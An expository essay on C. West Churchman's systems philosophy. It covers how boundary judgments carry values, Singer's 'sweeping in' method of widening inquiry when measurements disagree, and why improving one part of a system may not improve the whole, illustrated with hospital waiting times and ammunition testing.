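# Churchman's sweeping-in process and the ethics of where inquiry stops

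## Who was C. West Churchman, and what did he mean by a system and its boundary?

Charles West Churchman (1913–2004) was an American philosopher who helped found operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business operations, and became one of its most persistent critics. He argued that people cannot tell whether a plan improves anything until they have decided what belongs to the situation, and that each such decision stays open to challenge. He took the phrase "sweeping in" from his teacher Edgar A. Singer. It means bringing further facts, sciences and points of view into an inquiry when the present picture cannot explain or justify a conclusion. This raises an ethical problem, because an inquiry has to stop widening before anyone can make a decision, and wherever it stops, it leaves out some people and some harms. Hospital and transport planners face this problem,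 as do engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A philosopher among the planners

Churchman earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and then taught philosophy there. His background was in pragmatism, the American tradition that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them. In *Reframing Systems Thinking for Systems Changes*, Ing and Metcalf (2023) trace his intellectual lineage from the Metaphysical Club, a circle of early pragmatists, through Singer's experimentalism to operations research.

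Churchman came to that field through his work during the Second World War at the Frankford Arsenal, where he was responsible for methods of testing small-arms ammunition. The University of California's *In Memoriam C. West Churchman*, signed by three of his colleagues, presents this work in quality control as what led to all his later work. He moved to Wayne State University, then to the Case Institute of Technology, and in 1957 to Berkeley. That year he published *Introduction to Operations Research* with Leonard Arnoff and Russell Ackoff, whose doctoral dissertation he had supervised. It was the first textbook in the field, and most university courses relied on it in the early years. He also edited the journal *Management Science* for its first ten years.

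Churchman's books moved steadily away from technique. *Prediction and Optimal Decision* (1961) was followed by *Challenge to Reason* and *The Systems Approach* (both 1968). *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) treats research as something people can design well or badly. *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979) takes up politics, morality, religion and aesthetics, the four ways of judging that he thought would always resist planning for the whole. *Thought and Wisdom* appeared in 1982. Werner Ulrich, who studied under him at Berkeley and later built his own method on Churchman's ideas, remembers him as a founder of the field who never stopped criticising it. *A Tribute to C. West Churchman* (Ulrich, 2002) explains that Churchman wanted the field to keep the self-critical and ethical spirit of its beginnings.

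In *On Large Models of Systems*, a paper for a computing conference, Churchman (1966) criticized the belief that a mathematical model could grow until it took in the whole world. Such models were growing fast, and he imagined a day when citizens would tell a computer what they wanted and it would print out their laws. He accepted that values could be quantified, since people do it all the time in dollars or houses or deaths, and he saw no more reason to distrust a computer than an aircraft. But he called the belief in an all-inclusive model "dangerously wrong, pigheadedly wrong", because the people who held it never asked where their information came from or what assumptions were already built into it.

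### What makes something a system

Churchman (1962) held in *On Inquiring Systems* that a system has a purpose and parts that work together for the sake of the whole. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which almost anything with connected parts is a system.

Churchman built his idea of purpose from the example of an electric stove. Several positions of a knob will bring a pot of water to the boil, and Churchman, following Singer, grouped them by that common product into a "functional class". If a cook can turn the knob to any of these positions, boiling water is the cook's purpose, and the positions are alternative means to it, which the cook can rank from less to more effective. So something counts as a system in Churchman's sense only if there could have been alternatives to it and there is somebody whose intentions determine how those alternatives rank. The solar system, as modern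 astronomy describes it, meets neither condition.

Churchman gave a mathematical condition for the parts of a system. If *y* is the effectiveness of the whole system and *x* is the effectiveness of one part, then with all the other parts held fixed, *y* must never fall as *x* rises, and over some range it must rise. Churchman described this as a fairly weak requirement. The best state for one part may change when another part changes, so perfecting the parts one at a time need not produce the best whole (the root of what systems writers call suboptimization). The condition also presupposes that someone has already divided the system into parts, which he thought was the crucial problem of design. The designer has to decide what counts as a part and how to measure its effectiveness. A department on an organisation chart may not be a part at all if no measure of its success is steadily related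 to the success of the whole.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the checklists in his later books. *The Systems Viewpoint*, an article for business readers, reports five things Churchman told people to consider: the objectives of the whole system and its measures of performance, the environment, the resources, the components, and the management. The 1971 book gives a longer list, summarised in Open University teaching material, of nine conditions a well-designed system must meet. In these lists, the measure of performance is the quantity people use to judge whether the system is doing better or worse. Components are the parts, each with its own purpose, that jointly produce that quantity. The decision maker is whoever can change how the components perform. The environment is everything that affects performance but lies outside the decision maker's control; *The Systems Viewpoint* calls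 it "the fixed constraints".

The client, who has no heading in the shorter list, is the person whose interests the system serves. Because the nine conditions are standards for judging a design, "serves" is best read as "ought to serve." The client may not be the person who pays for the system or the person who runs it, and much of Churchman's ethics comes from that difference.

### Two questions for drawing the line

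The boundary is the line between what an inquiry counts as part of the system and what it does not. Under a simple rule attributed to Churchman, a factor that matters to the system's objectives belongs inside the boundary if the system can do something about it, and belongs to the environment if it cannot. A factor that does not matter to the objectives belongs to neither, however close at hand it is.

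This is a paraphrase, but it agrees in substance with what Churchman wrote in 1966 about how planners work. They look for a central quantity of which more is better, write down how each activity contributes to it, and then list the constraints within which they must stay. A factor that affects neither the quantity nor the constraints drops out of the problem. A constraint that the planner cannot change is part of the environment, but whether it counts as fixed depends partly on how hard anyone has tried to change it. In the same paper, Churchman noted that planners can use a mathematical technique, the "dual" of the original problem, to see how much each constraint limits the central quantity and judge whether to loosen or tighten it.

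Suppose the head of a hospital emergency department wants to shorten waiting times. Her measure of performance is the average time from a patient's arrival to being seen by a doctor. Her clients are the patients who come to the department. She is the decision maker, and she controls the staff rota, the layout of the rooms and the rules for who is seen first. The components of her system are reception, triage and the treatment rooms.

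The rota matters and she sets it, so it is inside the system. Ward beds matter a great deal, because patients whom the wards cannot admit stay in the department and take up its rooms, but another manager allocates those beds, so they are part of the environment. So are a hard winter and the evening hours of local family doctors, which affect how many people turn up. She leaves out the time patients spend travelling to the hospital, which doesn't affect her figures because she starts timing when they arrive.

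The answers change if the same problem goes to a regional health board that runs both the hospital and the family doctors. They change again if the board adopts a different objective and measures the time from a patient's first symptom to treatment.

| Factor | Department head, arrival to doctor | Regional board, arrival to doctor | Regional board, first symptom to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency staff rota | Inside | Inside | Inside |
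| Ward beds | Environment | Inside | Inside |
| Family doctors' evening hours | Environment | Inside | Inside |
| Patients' travel time | Left out | Left out | Inside |
| A hard winter | Environment | Environment | Environment |

When the department head and the board use the same measure, they differ only in their power to make decisions, and that difference alone brings the ward beds and the family doctors inside the system. When the board then changes its measure, travel time comes inside too, because the board can shorten it by opening clinics nearer to where people live. The buildings and the patients stay the same throughout. Real improvement projects also have to choose a boundary. *What Does a Systems Approach to Quality Improvement Look Like in Practice?* mentions boundaries around acute care or around a whole hospital, and notes that many projects now have to span hospital and primary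 care.

That paper and *Viewing the global health system as a complex adaptive system* both call such a boundary "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Once the department head's objective and powers are set, she cannot choose which side of the boundary the ward beds fall on. Evidence can show that the beds affect her waiting times, and the hospital's rules show that she does not control them. The freedom is in choosing that objective and in deciding to look at the problem from her position rather than the board's.

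### Why a boundary judgment involves values

A boundary judgment is a decision about which facts, values and people an inquiry will count as relevant. Much of it is factual, as the ward beds show. But things are relevant only to some purpose, and choosing the purpose means judging what is worth having and for whom. A measure of waiting time that starts at the hospital door leaves out the hour that a patient without a car spends on buses. The department head may have excellent reasons for choosing that measure, but they are reasons for caring about one kind of waiting more than another, and data about waiting times can't provide them.

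Churchman's view departed from earlier thinking about systems. *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring* reports a claim from the later literature that most earlier writers assumed the structure of reality fixed a system's boundaries. On that view, an analyst discovers the boundary. The Open University quotes a counterexample from the systems writer Geoffrey Vickers, who remarked that some professionals may properly regard a school as a generator of sewage. A drainage engineer and a head teacher can see the same school differently without either being mistaken, because their different purposes make different facts relevant.

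Midgley (2015), in *Systemic Intervention*, treats the link between boundary judgments and value judgments as Churchman's basic insight, and one of his own projects illustrates it. In the late 1990s he and his colleagues helped to design services for children under sixteen who were living on the streets. They had to decide whether to include the children in the design process or only the professionals who dealt with them. The children had specific concerns, and Midgley judged that a process confined to professionals would almost certainly have missed some of them. The choice of who took part therefore determined which facts would come to light. The project also gave the children the same planning methods as the adults, so that nobody could dismiss their proposals as the product of a game. Midgley's judgment about what the professionals would have missed is plausible, but it is an estimate,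 since nobody ran the project both ways.

People seldom make such judgments openly. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, observes that decision makers often take their boundaries for granted and so unknowingly impose their own values on people they never hear from. Ulrich's method centres on exposing these hidden judgments.

Facts also depend on boundaries in a less obvious way. In the 1966 paper, Churchman asks what it costs to carry out a given amount of some activity. An accountant can add up past payments for labour and materials, but the organisation may have managed the activity badly or paid the wrong prices. The planner wants to know what the activity costs when it is done properly, and that depends on how it relates to the organisation's other activities. The department head has the same difficulty with blood tests. Her records may show that results take fifty minutes,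 but whether she should treat that figure as a given in her plan depends on how the laboratory divides its time between her patients and everyone else's, and on whether that division is a good one. She cannot judge this from her records because she put the laboratory outside her boundary.

Churchman saw a circular problem in planning, since planners need sound information to build a model of the whole, but need some model of the whole to know which information is sound. As Midgley describes it, he responded by pushing the boundary outwards as far as possible to consider more people's values and concerns, stopping only where including more would make the result incomprehensible. According to the paper on global health systems, an analyst who draws the boundary too narrowly may miss important feedback, while one who draws it too broadly ends up with an analysis that has no meaning for the original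 problem.

The regional board's boundary is open to the same challenge as the department head's. Damp housing sends people to hospital, but the board does not build houses, so its inquiry treats housing as part of the environment. A critic can ask why, when a national government could act on housing, and can then ask the government the same question about whatever it has left outside. Each wider boundary rests on the same kind of judgment as the one it replaced and can be challenged in turn, which leaves open the question of where an inquiry may stop.

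## How does sweeping in work?

Churchman took his model for widening an inquiry from measurement, where people have found dependable ways to settle disagreements. *Singerian Inquiring Systems* (Churchman, 1970), a draft chapter for *The Design of Inquiring Systems*, draws on Singer's book *Experience and Reflection*. An inquiring system is any arrangement of people, rules and instruments that produces knowledge.

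People repeat a measurement, and if every reading agrees, they measure more finely until some readings differ. They then try to explain the differences. If their present picture of the situation cannot explain them, they sweep in a variable it left out.

### Standards and repeated readings

Churchman imagines a customer who buys a five-pound bag of sugar and finds at home that it weighs only four and a half pounds. The grocer weighs it on his own scale and gets five. They can take the bag to a druggist who has no stake in the quarrel and a more precise balance, which he regularly checks against standard weights. If the druggist sides with the customer and the grocer still objects, they can go to the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, which reports 4.5238 pounds.

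A standard, in this broad sense, is a set of operations that can in principle resolve any disagreement among the people who measure. The grocer could appeal beyond the Bureau to an international body, but appeals have to end somewhere, and they end at the Bureau because people who buy and sell by weight have agreed to stop there. Churchman calls such a group a "Lockean community", after the philosopher John Locke, because its members' agreement settles what they count as fact. The Bureau still has to justify its choices with a sound theory of why its methods work wherever they are used, and people can judge its work by how finely it measures and at what cost.

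Such agreement might still be a shared illusion. The pragmatist John Dewey would have said that a measurement is true to reality if using it works out satisfactorily, so the length of a desk is right if the desk fits the alcove. Churchman thought this answer weak because it rests a precise procedure on a very imprecise judgment. Most American drivers might have said that the petrol engine worked satisfactorily until they learned what it did to the air. He looked instead at the history of length measurement, in which agreement had improved from within a thousandth of an inch to within a hundred-millionth in about two hundred years. He joked about scholars who could estimate the number of angels to within one or two, and thought that such refinement mattered only when the agreement was of the right kind.

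### Why perfect agreement proves little

Suppose several careful observers lay a measuring rod against an object and report its length. The object, the rod, or both may change length between readings.

| Object | Rod | What the readings do |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Agree |
| Changes | Stays the same | Disagree |
| Stays the same | Changes | Disagree |
| Changes | Changes | May agree, if both change together |

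If the object and the rod are made of the same heat-sensitive material, they will change length together as the temperature of the room goes up and down. The observers then get the same number each time, just as they would if nothing had changed. Taking more readings can't help them tell which happened, because the readings would be identical either way. Identical readings also can't rule out a change too small for the markings on the rod to show.

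Similarly, in the emergency department from the last section, the reception clerk and the computer might both start timing when a patient registers. Their records would then agree perfectly, but both would omit the time patients spend queuing to register.

To tell these situations apart, somebody has to observe the observers. Only an outsider can judge whether an observer was competent, or whether her first reading swayed her second. Churchman (1966), in *Hegelian Inquiring System*, had already argued that agreement with no control on it is only a convention, and that a programmer could change such a convention among computers at will. He thought that even a simple property such as "green" needed a "watchdog" of this kind before anyone could call it objective.

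### The rule of refinement

Singer's practical answer was a rule that whenever all the readings are identical, the observers must measure more finely until some disagree.

The rule assumes that people can always divide a meaningful description into narrower ones. Churchman gives four conditions for dividing, or "partitioning", a description P into P₁, P₂, and so on up to Pₙ:

- There are at least two narrower descriptions.
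- If the observers judge that a thing is any one of them, they must also judge that it is P.
- If they judge that a thing is P, they must judge that it is at least one of the narrower descriptions.
- They never judge that a thing is two of them at once.

In the 1962 paper, Churchman used the report "A is green" as an example. If everyone agrees on it, the observers must choose between light, plain and dark green. If they still agree, someone divides the chosen shade again. The 1962 version also required that the narrower descriptions could be ordered, as shades can. The 1970 list drops this condition and allows divisions that rest only on a community's agreement, such as the chemists' list of elements. Numbers meet the conditions most easily, since anyone can add a decimal place.

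Churchman warned that an inquiry that always subdivides may exclude a whole side of nature. His example was the unique individual, whom nobody can reach by adding ever finer categories.

Refinement gives inquirers a way to choose between rival explanations. If two contrary hypotheses both fit the readings, at least one of them should fail at some finer level. Churchman thought this assumption too simple, because general hypotheses are very resilient and people use them to decide what the readings are. The safer claim is that refinement will eventually force inquirers to make a decision about their hypothesis or their data.

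In Churchman's account, a Lockean observer stops inquiring once objectivity is established, while a Singerian observer treats agreement as a problem. The Singerian observer accepts a report as fact only when it belongs to, or follows from, a set of differing reports that some theory has reconciled, so a single reading that nobody has contradicted doesn't qualify.

### What to do when readings disagree

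Some disagreement is only due to chance, so the inquirers first have to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. For lengths, they can use statistics. Willink (2024), in *A test of measurement results with increased sensitivity to inconsistency*, showed that a standard test works better when it compares each value with the weighted mean of all the others instead of the overall mean, because a stray value pulls the overall mean towards itself and so looks less stray than it is. Churchman remarked that for urban housing or income tax, inquirers have to rely on politics and law to decide which differences matter.

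If the difference does matter, he allows three responses. The inquirers can revise the hypothesis, by adding variables or changing its mathematical form. They can revise how they adjust the readings, which includes throwing out some they judge to be badly taken. Or they can tolerate the inconsistency until they have more evidence. The 1962 paper adds that when no theory fits all the readings, inquirers work with several contradictory ones until somebody finds a better one. Churchman admitted that in practice inquirers more often have no satisfactory theory than too many.

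Inquirers can use sweeping in for either kind of revision. They bring in a variable from outside their current model, along with the laws that govern it, and use it to explain the misfit.

### Barrel wear and the astronomers' clocks

Churchman's main example comes from testing ammunition, which had been his job during the war. Testers fire a sample of bullets through a standard barrel and measure how fast they leave it. They begin by assuming that nothing changes from one shot to the next, but the barrel wears and the speeds fall. Churchman lets the testers treat the fall as a straight line. Once they estimate its slope, they can work out what each reading would have been with a new barrel.

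In an invented example, a bullet leaves a new barrel at 900 metres per second, and earlier tests show that the speed falls by 2 metres per second with each shot. The adjusted speed is the reading plus 2 for every earlier shot. The sixth shot follows five others, so a reading of 890 becomes 890 + (2 × 5) = 900.

| Shot | Reading (m/s) | Adjusted for wear | Cartridge temperature | Adjusted for wear and temperature |
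|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 20 °C | 900 |
| 2 | 902 | 904 | 24 °C | 900 |
| 3 | 896 | 900 | 20 °C | 900 |
| 4 | 890 | 896 | 16 °C | 900 |
| 5 | 896 | 904 | 24 °C | 900 |
| 6 | 890 | 900 | 20 °C | 900 |

After the correction for wear, the speeds still range from 896 to 904. If that is more than chance would produce, the testers need another variable. They notice that some cartridges had been lying in the sun and others in the shade. If separate tests show that each degree adds 1 metre per second, they can adjust every reading to 20 °C, and all six come out at 900. Real data would never be this tidy, but the readings in this example now agree completely, so by the rule of refinement the testers should start measuring in tenths of a metre per second.

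In Churchman's account, the object being measured changes, since the testers are measuring a bullet's speed at the end of the barrel. The barrel could equally count as part of the instrument, because the army wants to know about the bullets. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the choice affects whether the testers call barrel wear a fact about the ammunition or a fault in the test.

The other example is the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel. Churchman writes that Bessel accounted for discrepancies by sweeping in the reaction times of observers. Astronomers used to time when a star crossed a wire in the telescope, and two of them watching the same star could record different times. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose timings differed from his own by about eight-tenths of a second. In Churchman's terms, Maskelyne discarded the assistant's readings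 as badly taken.

Bessel studied how he and other practised observers differed. According to Hoffmann's *Constant differences* (2007), he reported the error in 1823 but never called it the "personal equation", its present name. If the difference between two observers is constant, astronomers can correct for it without knowing its cause. *Astronomers Mark Time* (2008) notes that Wilhelm Wundt modelled his reaction-time experiments on the phenomenon later in the century. So Churchman's one sentence compresses several decades. The Swiss astronomer Adolph Hirsch is a clearer case of one science needing another. Canales recounts that he came to think only physiological experiments could solve some of his problems in astronomy.

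The view of measurement behind these examples has held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a group of "model-based" accounts, according to which measuring something means assigning values coherently to the parameters of a model of some process. The ammunition testers do something close to this, since their adjusted figures have meaning only within their model of how barrels wear.

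### Can adjustment save any theory?

Churchman himself raised the worry that if inquirers may adjust both their picture of the world and their data, they could protect any belief they like. His example was Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the earth at the centre of the universe for centuries through very flexible adjustments.

He replied that the worry comes from a wish for authority, for some part of the inquiry to turn to when in doubt. A Singerian inquiry has no such part. Control is spread throughout it, so inquirers must bring in "the whole breadth of inquiry" to check what they are doing.

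This is a reasonable answer for the bullets, because people can check the correction for wear without using the six readings. They can measure the bore of the barrel or fire the same ammunition from a new barrel, and the figure of 2 metres per second has to hold for the next batch too. If the testers could choose a separate correction for each shot, they could turn any six readings into 900, and the agreement would be worthless. When a variable is brought in with its laws, people can test it against evidence from elsewhere, which may go against the person who wanted to include it.

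The reply is much weaker when no other science has independent evidence about the new variable. An inquirer who blames every awkward result on the observer's mood, but has no way to measure mood, is also sweeping in a variable. Churchman gives no rule for deciding when a theory has needed too many repairs. He calls this problem of when and how to revise one's basic picture of the world "Kant's problem" and considers it the hardest part of Singer's design.

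Churchman's 1962 paper offers some discipline. In it, inquirers keep a theory until the unexplained differences become intolerable or somebody proposes an alternative that works equally well. They then look for finer tests that might distinguish the two. This only works if somebody is proposing alternatives, which a comfortable community may not do.

### The catalogue of sciences

It would help inquirers to have a list of places to look for missing variables. Singer made one by taking the sciences in a traditional order and noting what each adds to those before it. Churchman summarises it roughly as follows:

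| Science | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Logic | The starting point |
| Arithmetic | Number |
| Geometry | Points, lines, planes and the laws of space |
| Kinematics | Time and the laws of motion without forces |
| Mechanics | Mass |
| Physics | Groups, fields and statistical laws |
| Biology | Function, organism and purpose |
| Psychology | Mind |
| Sociology | Groups of minds |
| Ethics | Ultimate purpose and moral laws |

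Barrel wear and temperature come from physics, and Bessel's correction from psychology.

Churchman had serious doubts about the list. Some logicians deny that arithmetic adds anything to logic, and relativity theory makes it hard to separate time from geometry. Biologists were arguing about whether they needed the concept of purpose, while computer scientists used it to describe machines. Churchman also thought Singer was confused about what "adding" a concept meant. Singer sometimes treated a new concept as one that the earlier sciences could not define, but he defined life and purpose in physical terms.

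The order is also a poor guide to searching. Churchman calls it foolish to start with the sciences near the top of the list and work down. Laboratories that follow the same procedure often get different results simply because they trained their staff differently, so it would be a waste to test every physical variable before asking about the training. He also sees no reason to begin with logic, since one can regard logic as having grown out of social communication, and so as a branch of sociology.

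Without its order, the catalogue is a set of reminders. It can prompt an ammunition tester to think about how the crew learned to read the instruments. But it doesn't include which explanations are likely or how much work each would take to check, and she needs some idea of both to decide what to try first and when she has tried enough.

### Findings as instructions

Singer preferred to report that "the object observed" is "to be taken as" having some property P, plus or minus an uncertainty E. He thought "X is P" was the wrong form because a later reading may always upset a result. For the bullets, one might report that the rounds observed are to be taken as leaving a new barrel at 900 metres per second, plus or minus 3.

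Churchman explains the purpose of each change. The phrase "the object observed" allows for the possibility that the thing people measured differs from the thing they asked about, as a sample may differ from the whole batch. The margin shows how far off the figure might be. "Is to be taken as" turns the finding into an instruction that the community of inquirers gives itself under its own rules.

The article *theory of measurement* says that scientists now routinely give some indication of probable error with any really significant physical measurement. Whoever sets this margin helps decide which things count as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that approximate equality does not carry over from one comparison to the next. If the testers count speeds within 3 metres per second as equal, then 900 equals 902 and 902 equals 904, but 900 does not equal 904.

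The instruction is the more radical change. Churchman held that an inquiring community speaks only of what ought to be done, and that people say "is" only for convenience, when they want to leave out the uncertainty. He concluded that how science gets from facts to values is not a puzzle, because on this account scientific statements are already instructions.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. An instruction to use the figure of 900 is about what to accept, and it gives nobody a reason to issue the ammunition, let alone fire it. Churchman says that the community also judges whether the actions that follow from a finding are ethically appropriate. If so, the community has to make that judgment itself, because rewording the finding doesn't supply it. Singer's wording does establish that accepting a finding is something people do and can be asked to justify, which also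 matters when deciding whether it is right to stop inquiry.

### Seeking dissent

The rule of refinement applies to identical readings, and Churchman extends it to readings whose differences everyone finds acceptable. Another hypothesis might fit those readings just as well, so when theory and data agree, he says, "then is the time to rock the boat". He thinks professors with well-established theories should encourage their students to attack those theories with equally plausible ones.

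Churchman thought inquiry needs people who defend the established methods and theories as well as people who attack them, and he did not want the attackers to win every time. Singer's design aims to intensify the dispute between the two sides. The defence against endless adjustment depends on having rivals, and this dispute supplies them.

It also shows why the process has no end point on any issue. Every outcome leads to more work. If the readings agree, the inquirers refine them. If they differ by a tolerable amount, someone should propose a rival theory, and if they differ by more than that, something has to be revised. A particular dispute can still end. The customer and grocer stop quarrelling over the sugar because they have agreed to accept the Bureau's figure, but the Bureau has to keep examining and improving its own methods.

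There is little evidence on how well this process works in practice. *Singerian Inquiring Organizations* (Croasdell, Paradice and Courtney, 1998) turned it into advice that companies should measure, replicate, sweep in new concepts when results disagree and upset the status quo when they agree. The paper gives examples of similar existing practices, such as continuous quality improvement, but doesn't test whether companies that follow the advice do better. A later article, *Churchman's Inquirers as Design Templates For Knowledge Management Systems*, repeats the view, from two researchers who had long worked with Churchman's ideas, that Singerian systems are "virtually nonexistent".

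### From measurement to the design of society

Near the end of the draft, Churchman turns from measurement to the purpose of inquiry, which he says is to make people able to choose the right means to the ends they desire. Singer valued this ability in his ethics and did not rank the ends themselves. But one person may want to take away another's life or liberty, so inquiry needs a cooperative environment in which people want goals that help others reach theirs. People also need inquiry to bring about this cooperation. Churchman concludes that anyone who designs an inquiring system ends up designing the whole social system.

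The client then becomes all mankind, perhaps including the dead, whose intentions the living might regard as no less sacred than their own. The measure of performance becomes the scientific and educational excellence of all society, though Churchman admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure it. Singer used to speculate that the statistical spread in measurements of a physical constant, such as the speed of light, might stand in for it.

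By the time of *Thought and Wisdom* (1982), the wider sense of sweeping in had become the main one, and the process no longer had to start with inconsistent readings. In passages quoted in a Quality Digest article, Churchman says that any specific question eventually requires answers to more and more questions, and he tells planners to sweep in the political causes of badly run institutions such as prisons.

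The argument from cooperation doesn't justify such a large step. Researchers depend on a peaceful society, as they depend on the harvest, but that only gives them a reason to pay attention to both. Under the rule for boundaries in the last section, anything that matters but that the designer cannot change belongs to the environment. Churchman first lists cooperation as part of the environment, before remarking on how fuzzy the boundaries have become.

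Moral disagreement also differs from a scatter of readings. The ammunition testers widen their inquiry when readings don't fit, and they can tell that they have succeeded when the adjusted readings agree. Suppose instead that two patients disagree about whether a hospital should count travel time as part of the wait. The health board may sweep in incomes and bus timetables and discover that one patient has a car and the other does not, which explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. An astronomer could rightly subtract an observer's habitual delay, but if the board "corrected" the other patient's complaint because she comes by bus, it would discard what she was trying to tell it.

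Churchman's standards make the difficulty worse. He judged a measuring system by how well it resolves disagreements, and thought that if income means the real value a person receives, nobody can measure it even approximately. In the 1966 draft, he had suggested that one way to do better in a fight over resources is for each side to state what the other needs as well as what it needs itself, without anyone assuming in advance that people are the best judges of their own case. The board would then have two accounts of each need, which could expose an exaggeration or a need that somebody had been too proud to mention. This would still not settle how much one person's need should count against another's.

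Churchman also did not claim to have shown that wider inquiry makes life better. When a scientist says that science must lead the way to progress, he asks the reader to notice who is speaking. Someone might grant that science keeps producing knowledge and still doubt that its net benefit has been positive. Churchman says that whether there is progress or merely change depends on where you are. People at home in the established order see steady improvement, while those who have left it on what he calls a hero's journey see only change. He leaves the matter as a question of mood, which is honest but gives a doubter no reason to pursue wider inquiry.

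The comparison with measurement supports a narrower conclusion, that people have a factual reason to consult others whose position differs from theirs. Whether a plan has improved people's lives is partly a factual question, and people who share the same position can agree on the answer and all be wrong, just as a rod won't show that an object has expanded in a warm room if the rod has expanded equally. If everyone on the health board drives to work, their agreement that the hospital is easy to reach is poor evidence. Even if they care only about getting their facts right, they have good reason to ask somebody who takes the bus. But the claim that they owe it to that person to ask also requires the premise that the hospital ought to serve that person, which Churchman assumed when he named all mankind as the client.

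## Why would improving one part require looking at the whole?

Most people assume that they can improve a school, a road or a hospital without understanding the rest of society. Churchman thought this assumption ran deep in Western thought and hid a serious problem about what improvement means. In a 1968 passage quoted in Wikiquote's *C. West Churchman*, he describes a society divided into functional parts, each with its own standard of improvement and as free as possible from interference by the others. In *Challenge to Reason*, published that year, he asked how anyone can design improvement in a large system without understanding the whole and, if nobody can, how anyone could come to understand the whole.

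### The argument in four steps

Churchman's reasoning is spread over several books and talks. Its main steps are these:

1. To improve a part of a system is to make the whole better by changing that part.
2. How a change in one part affects the whole depends on what the other parts do.
3. So no claim to have improved a part is secure until somebody has considered the whole.
4. Nobody ever fully knows the whole.

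If all four are right, no claim to have improved anything is ever completely secure.

Operations researchers had accepted from the start that a change to one part should be judged by its effect on the whole. In their 1957 textbook, Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff call a decision optimal when it is best for the organization as a whole. Churchman later made the standard stricter. In *Thought and Wisdom* he wrote that his philosophical life rested on whether the human intellect can "secure" improvement in the human condition, meaning improvement that lasts over time in the larger system. He suggested that the food programmes of the previous quarter century might have left world starvation worse than it would have been without them. Establishing this would take a great deal of evidence.

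A nurse who relieves a patient's pain might object that she has improved something whatever happens elsewhere. Churchman can agree that the patient is better off. The whole includes the patient, so his relief is a gain to the whole unless it causes a greater loss elsewhere, for instance because the drug runs out before a sicker patient arrives. On this reading, the first step is only that a local gain doesn't prove an overall improvement. Someone who thinks a promise is binding regardless of its effect on the whole will still disagree, and Churchman counted morality among the "enemies" of his approach because moral judgments are not based on the whole system.

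The second step of Churchman's argument relies on an idea from economics. In *Ethics of Large Systems*, a talk to the deans of Episcopal cathedrals, Churchman (1967) said that planners can't find out what a school or a freeway costs just by looking at the bill. Whatever they use to build it is no longer available for anything else, so somebody has to give something up. Economists call the value of what people give up the "opportunity cost". Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, was in a fierce public argument over cutting the state's spending on mental health, and Churchman thought both sides were arguing about opportunity cost. Reagan apparently believed that the state was sacrificing too much elsewhere to pay for this care, and his opponents did not.

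Churchman added that planners also have to ask whether anyone would have used the money well. Suppose a town pays $2 million for a school. If it would otherwise have built a clinic worth $3 million to its patients, the school has cost the town $3 million. If the council would have spent the money on a ceremonial gate worth half a million to the townspeople, the school has cost them far less than $2 million. So stating what a school costs requires a judgment about how the rest of the town works.

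On the fourth step, Churchman told the deans that Plato, Aristotle, Hobbes and Marx had each tried to describe the whole social system, but that none of their pictures was detailed or trustworthy enough to plan with. He knew of no method that would let planners firmly estimate the true costs and benefits of a social change. Planners also can't forecast the future and don't know how to weigh the next generation against this one. Few people would dispute that nobody knows the whole, but the third step depends on how much of it a person has to know before calling a change an improvement, and Churchman assumed an answer to that question more than he argued for one.

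### When a better part makes a worse whole

Suboptimization means improving a part by its own measure while the whole gains nothing or gets worse. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Suboptimization*, citing a 1965 work by Machol, gives the case where the whole gets worse as the stronger version of the principle.

Ackoff's favourite example of the stronger version, given in The Systems Thinker's *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, is that putting a Rolls-Royce engine in a Hyundai can leave the car unable to run. In The Systems Thinker's *Transforming the Systems Movement*, he claims that improving parts separately usually fails to improve the whole. He also describes an architect who sketches the whole house before putting rooms into it, and who will make a room worse if that makes the house better. These examples don't establish how often improving a part fails to improve the whole,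 and mechanics routinely make cars run better by replacing worn parts.

Under Churchman's condition for a part, making a part more effective cannot harm the whole if the other parts stay fixed. So if improving a part harms the whole, either someone measured the part wrongly or the other parts changed. The Rolls-Royce engine is an example of wrong measurement, because power is a poor measure of what an engine contributes to a small car.

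Changing one part of a system can change other parts. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, describes planners who try to relieve city traffic by building highways without thinking about where people settle. Developers build houses along the highways, and the new households add cars until the roads are as clogged as before. Even if the planners measured traffic accurately, they were wrong to treat the pattern of housing as fixed when their own highways were going to change it.

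### The branch bank, the prison and the hospital

A part may also work well and harm nothing around it, yet no longer be needed. In his 1966 paper on large models, Churchman imagined an analyst who sets out to model the entire financial system of the United States. The analyst describes the branch banks by what customers require and what services the branches provide, then looks for the best way to run them. But much of what a branch bank does is store and retrieve financial information. Seeing this, the analyst can ask whether a branch is a sensible way to do it, and whether people need cheques and banknotes, which Churchman thought antiquated. An analyst who only entered the data he found would never reach these questions. Churchman listed similar questions that reasonable people were asking at the time, such as whether cities really need private cars and freeways, and whether anyone really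 needs libraries.

Cards and online banking have since taken over much of what cheques and notes did in 1966, so his question was practical. He concluded that to judge whether a subsystem is appropriate, one must understand the whole system it belongs to. The example requires looking beyond the length of the queue at the counter, but not at the whole system. To suspect that cheques were out of date, an analyst had to know what cheques were for and what computers could do. To decide whether to close a branch, the analyst would also have to know which customers could not manage without it.

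Quality Digest quotes Churchman's advice to look for the political causes of badly run prisons and hospitals instead of looking for ways to make them run more smoothly. Suppose a prison governor halves the time it takes to admit new prisoners, and the courts respond by sending more people there. If many of them should not be in prison, the faster admissions have done harm. In *The Systems Approach*, Churchman similarly complained that the old-fashioned efficiency expert tidies up one part and upsets the larger system. He added that a system's real objectives are not always its stated ones, and gave the example of cities run in the interest of the rich.

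Still, planners can often improve a part and study the whole at the same time, though Churchman presents these as a choice. Mending the prison's heating helps the people inside this winter and need not delay an inquiry into sentencing. His advice is better where the repair removes the pressure for reform. If the emergency department from the first section becomes very good at treating people who only needed a family doctor, the health board may find it easier to leave the doctors' surgeries shut in the evenings. The department head can't learn this from her waiting times, which will have improved.

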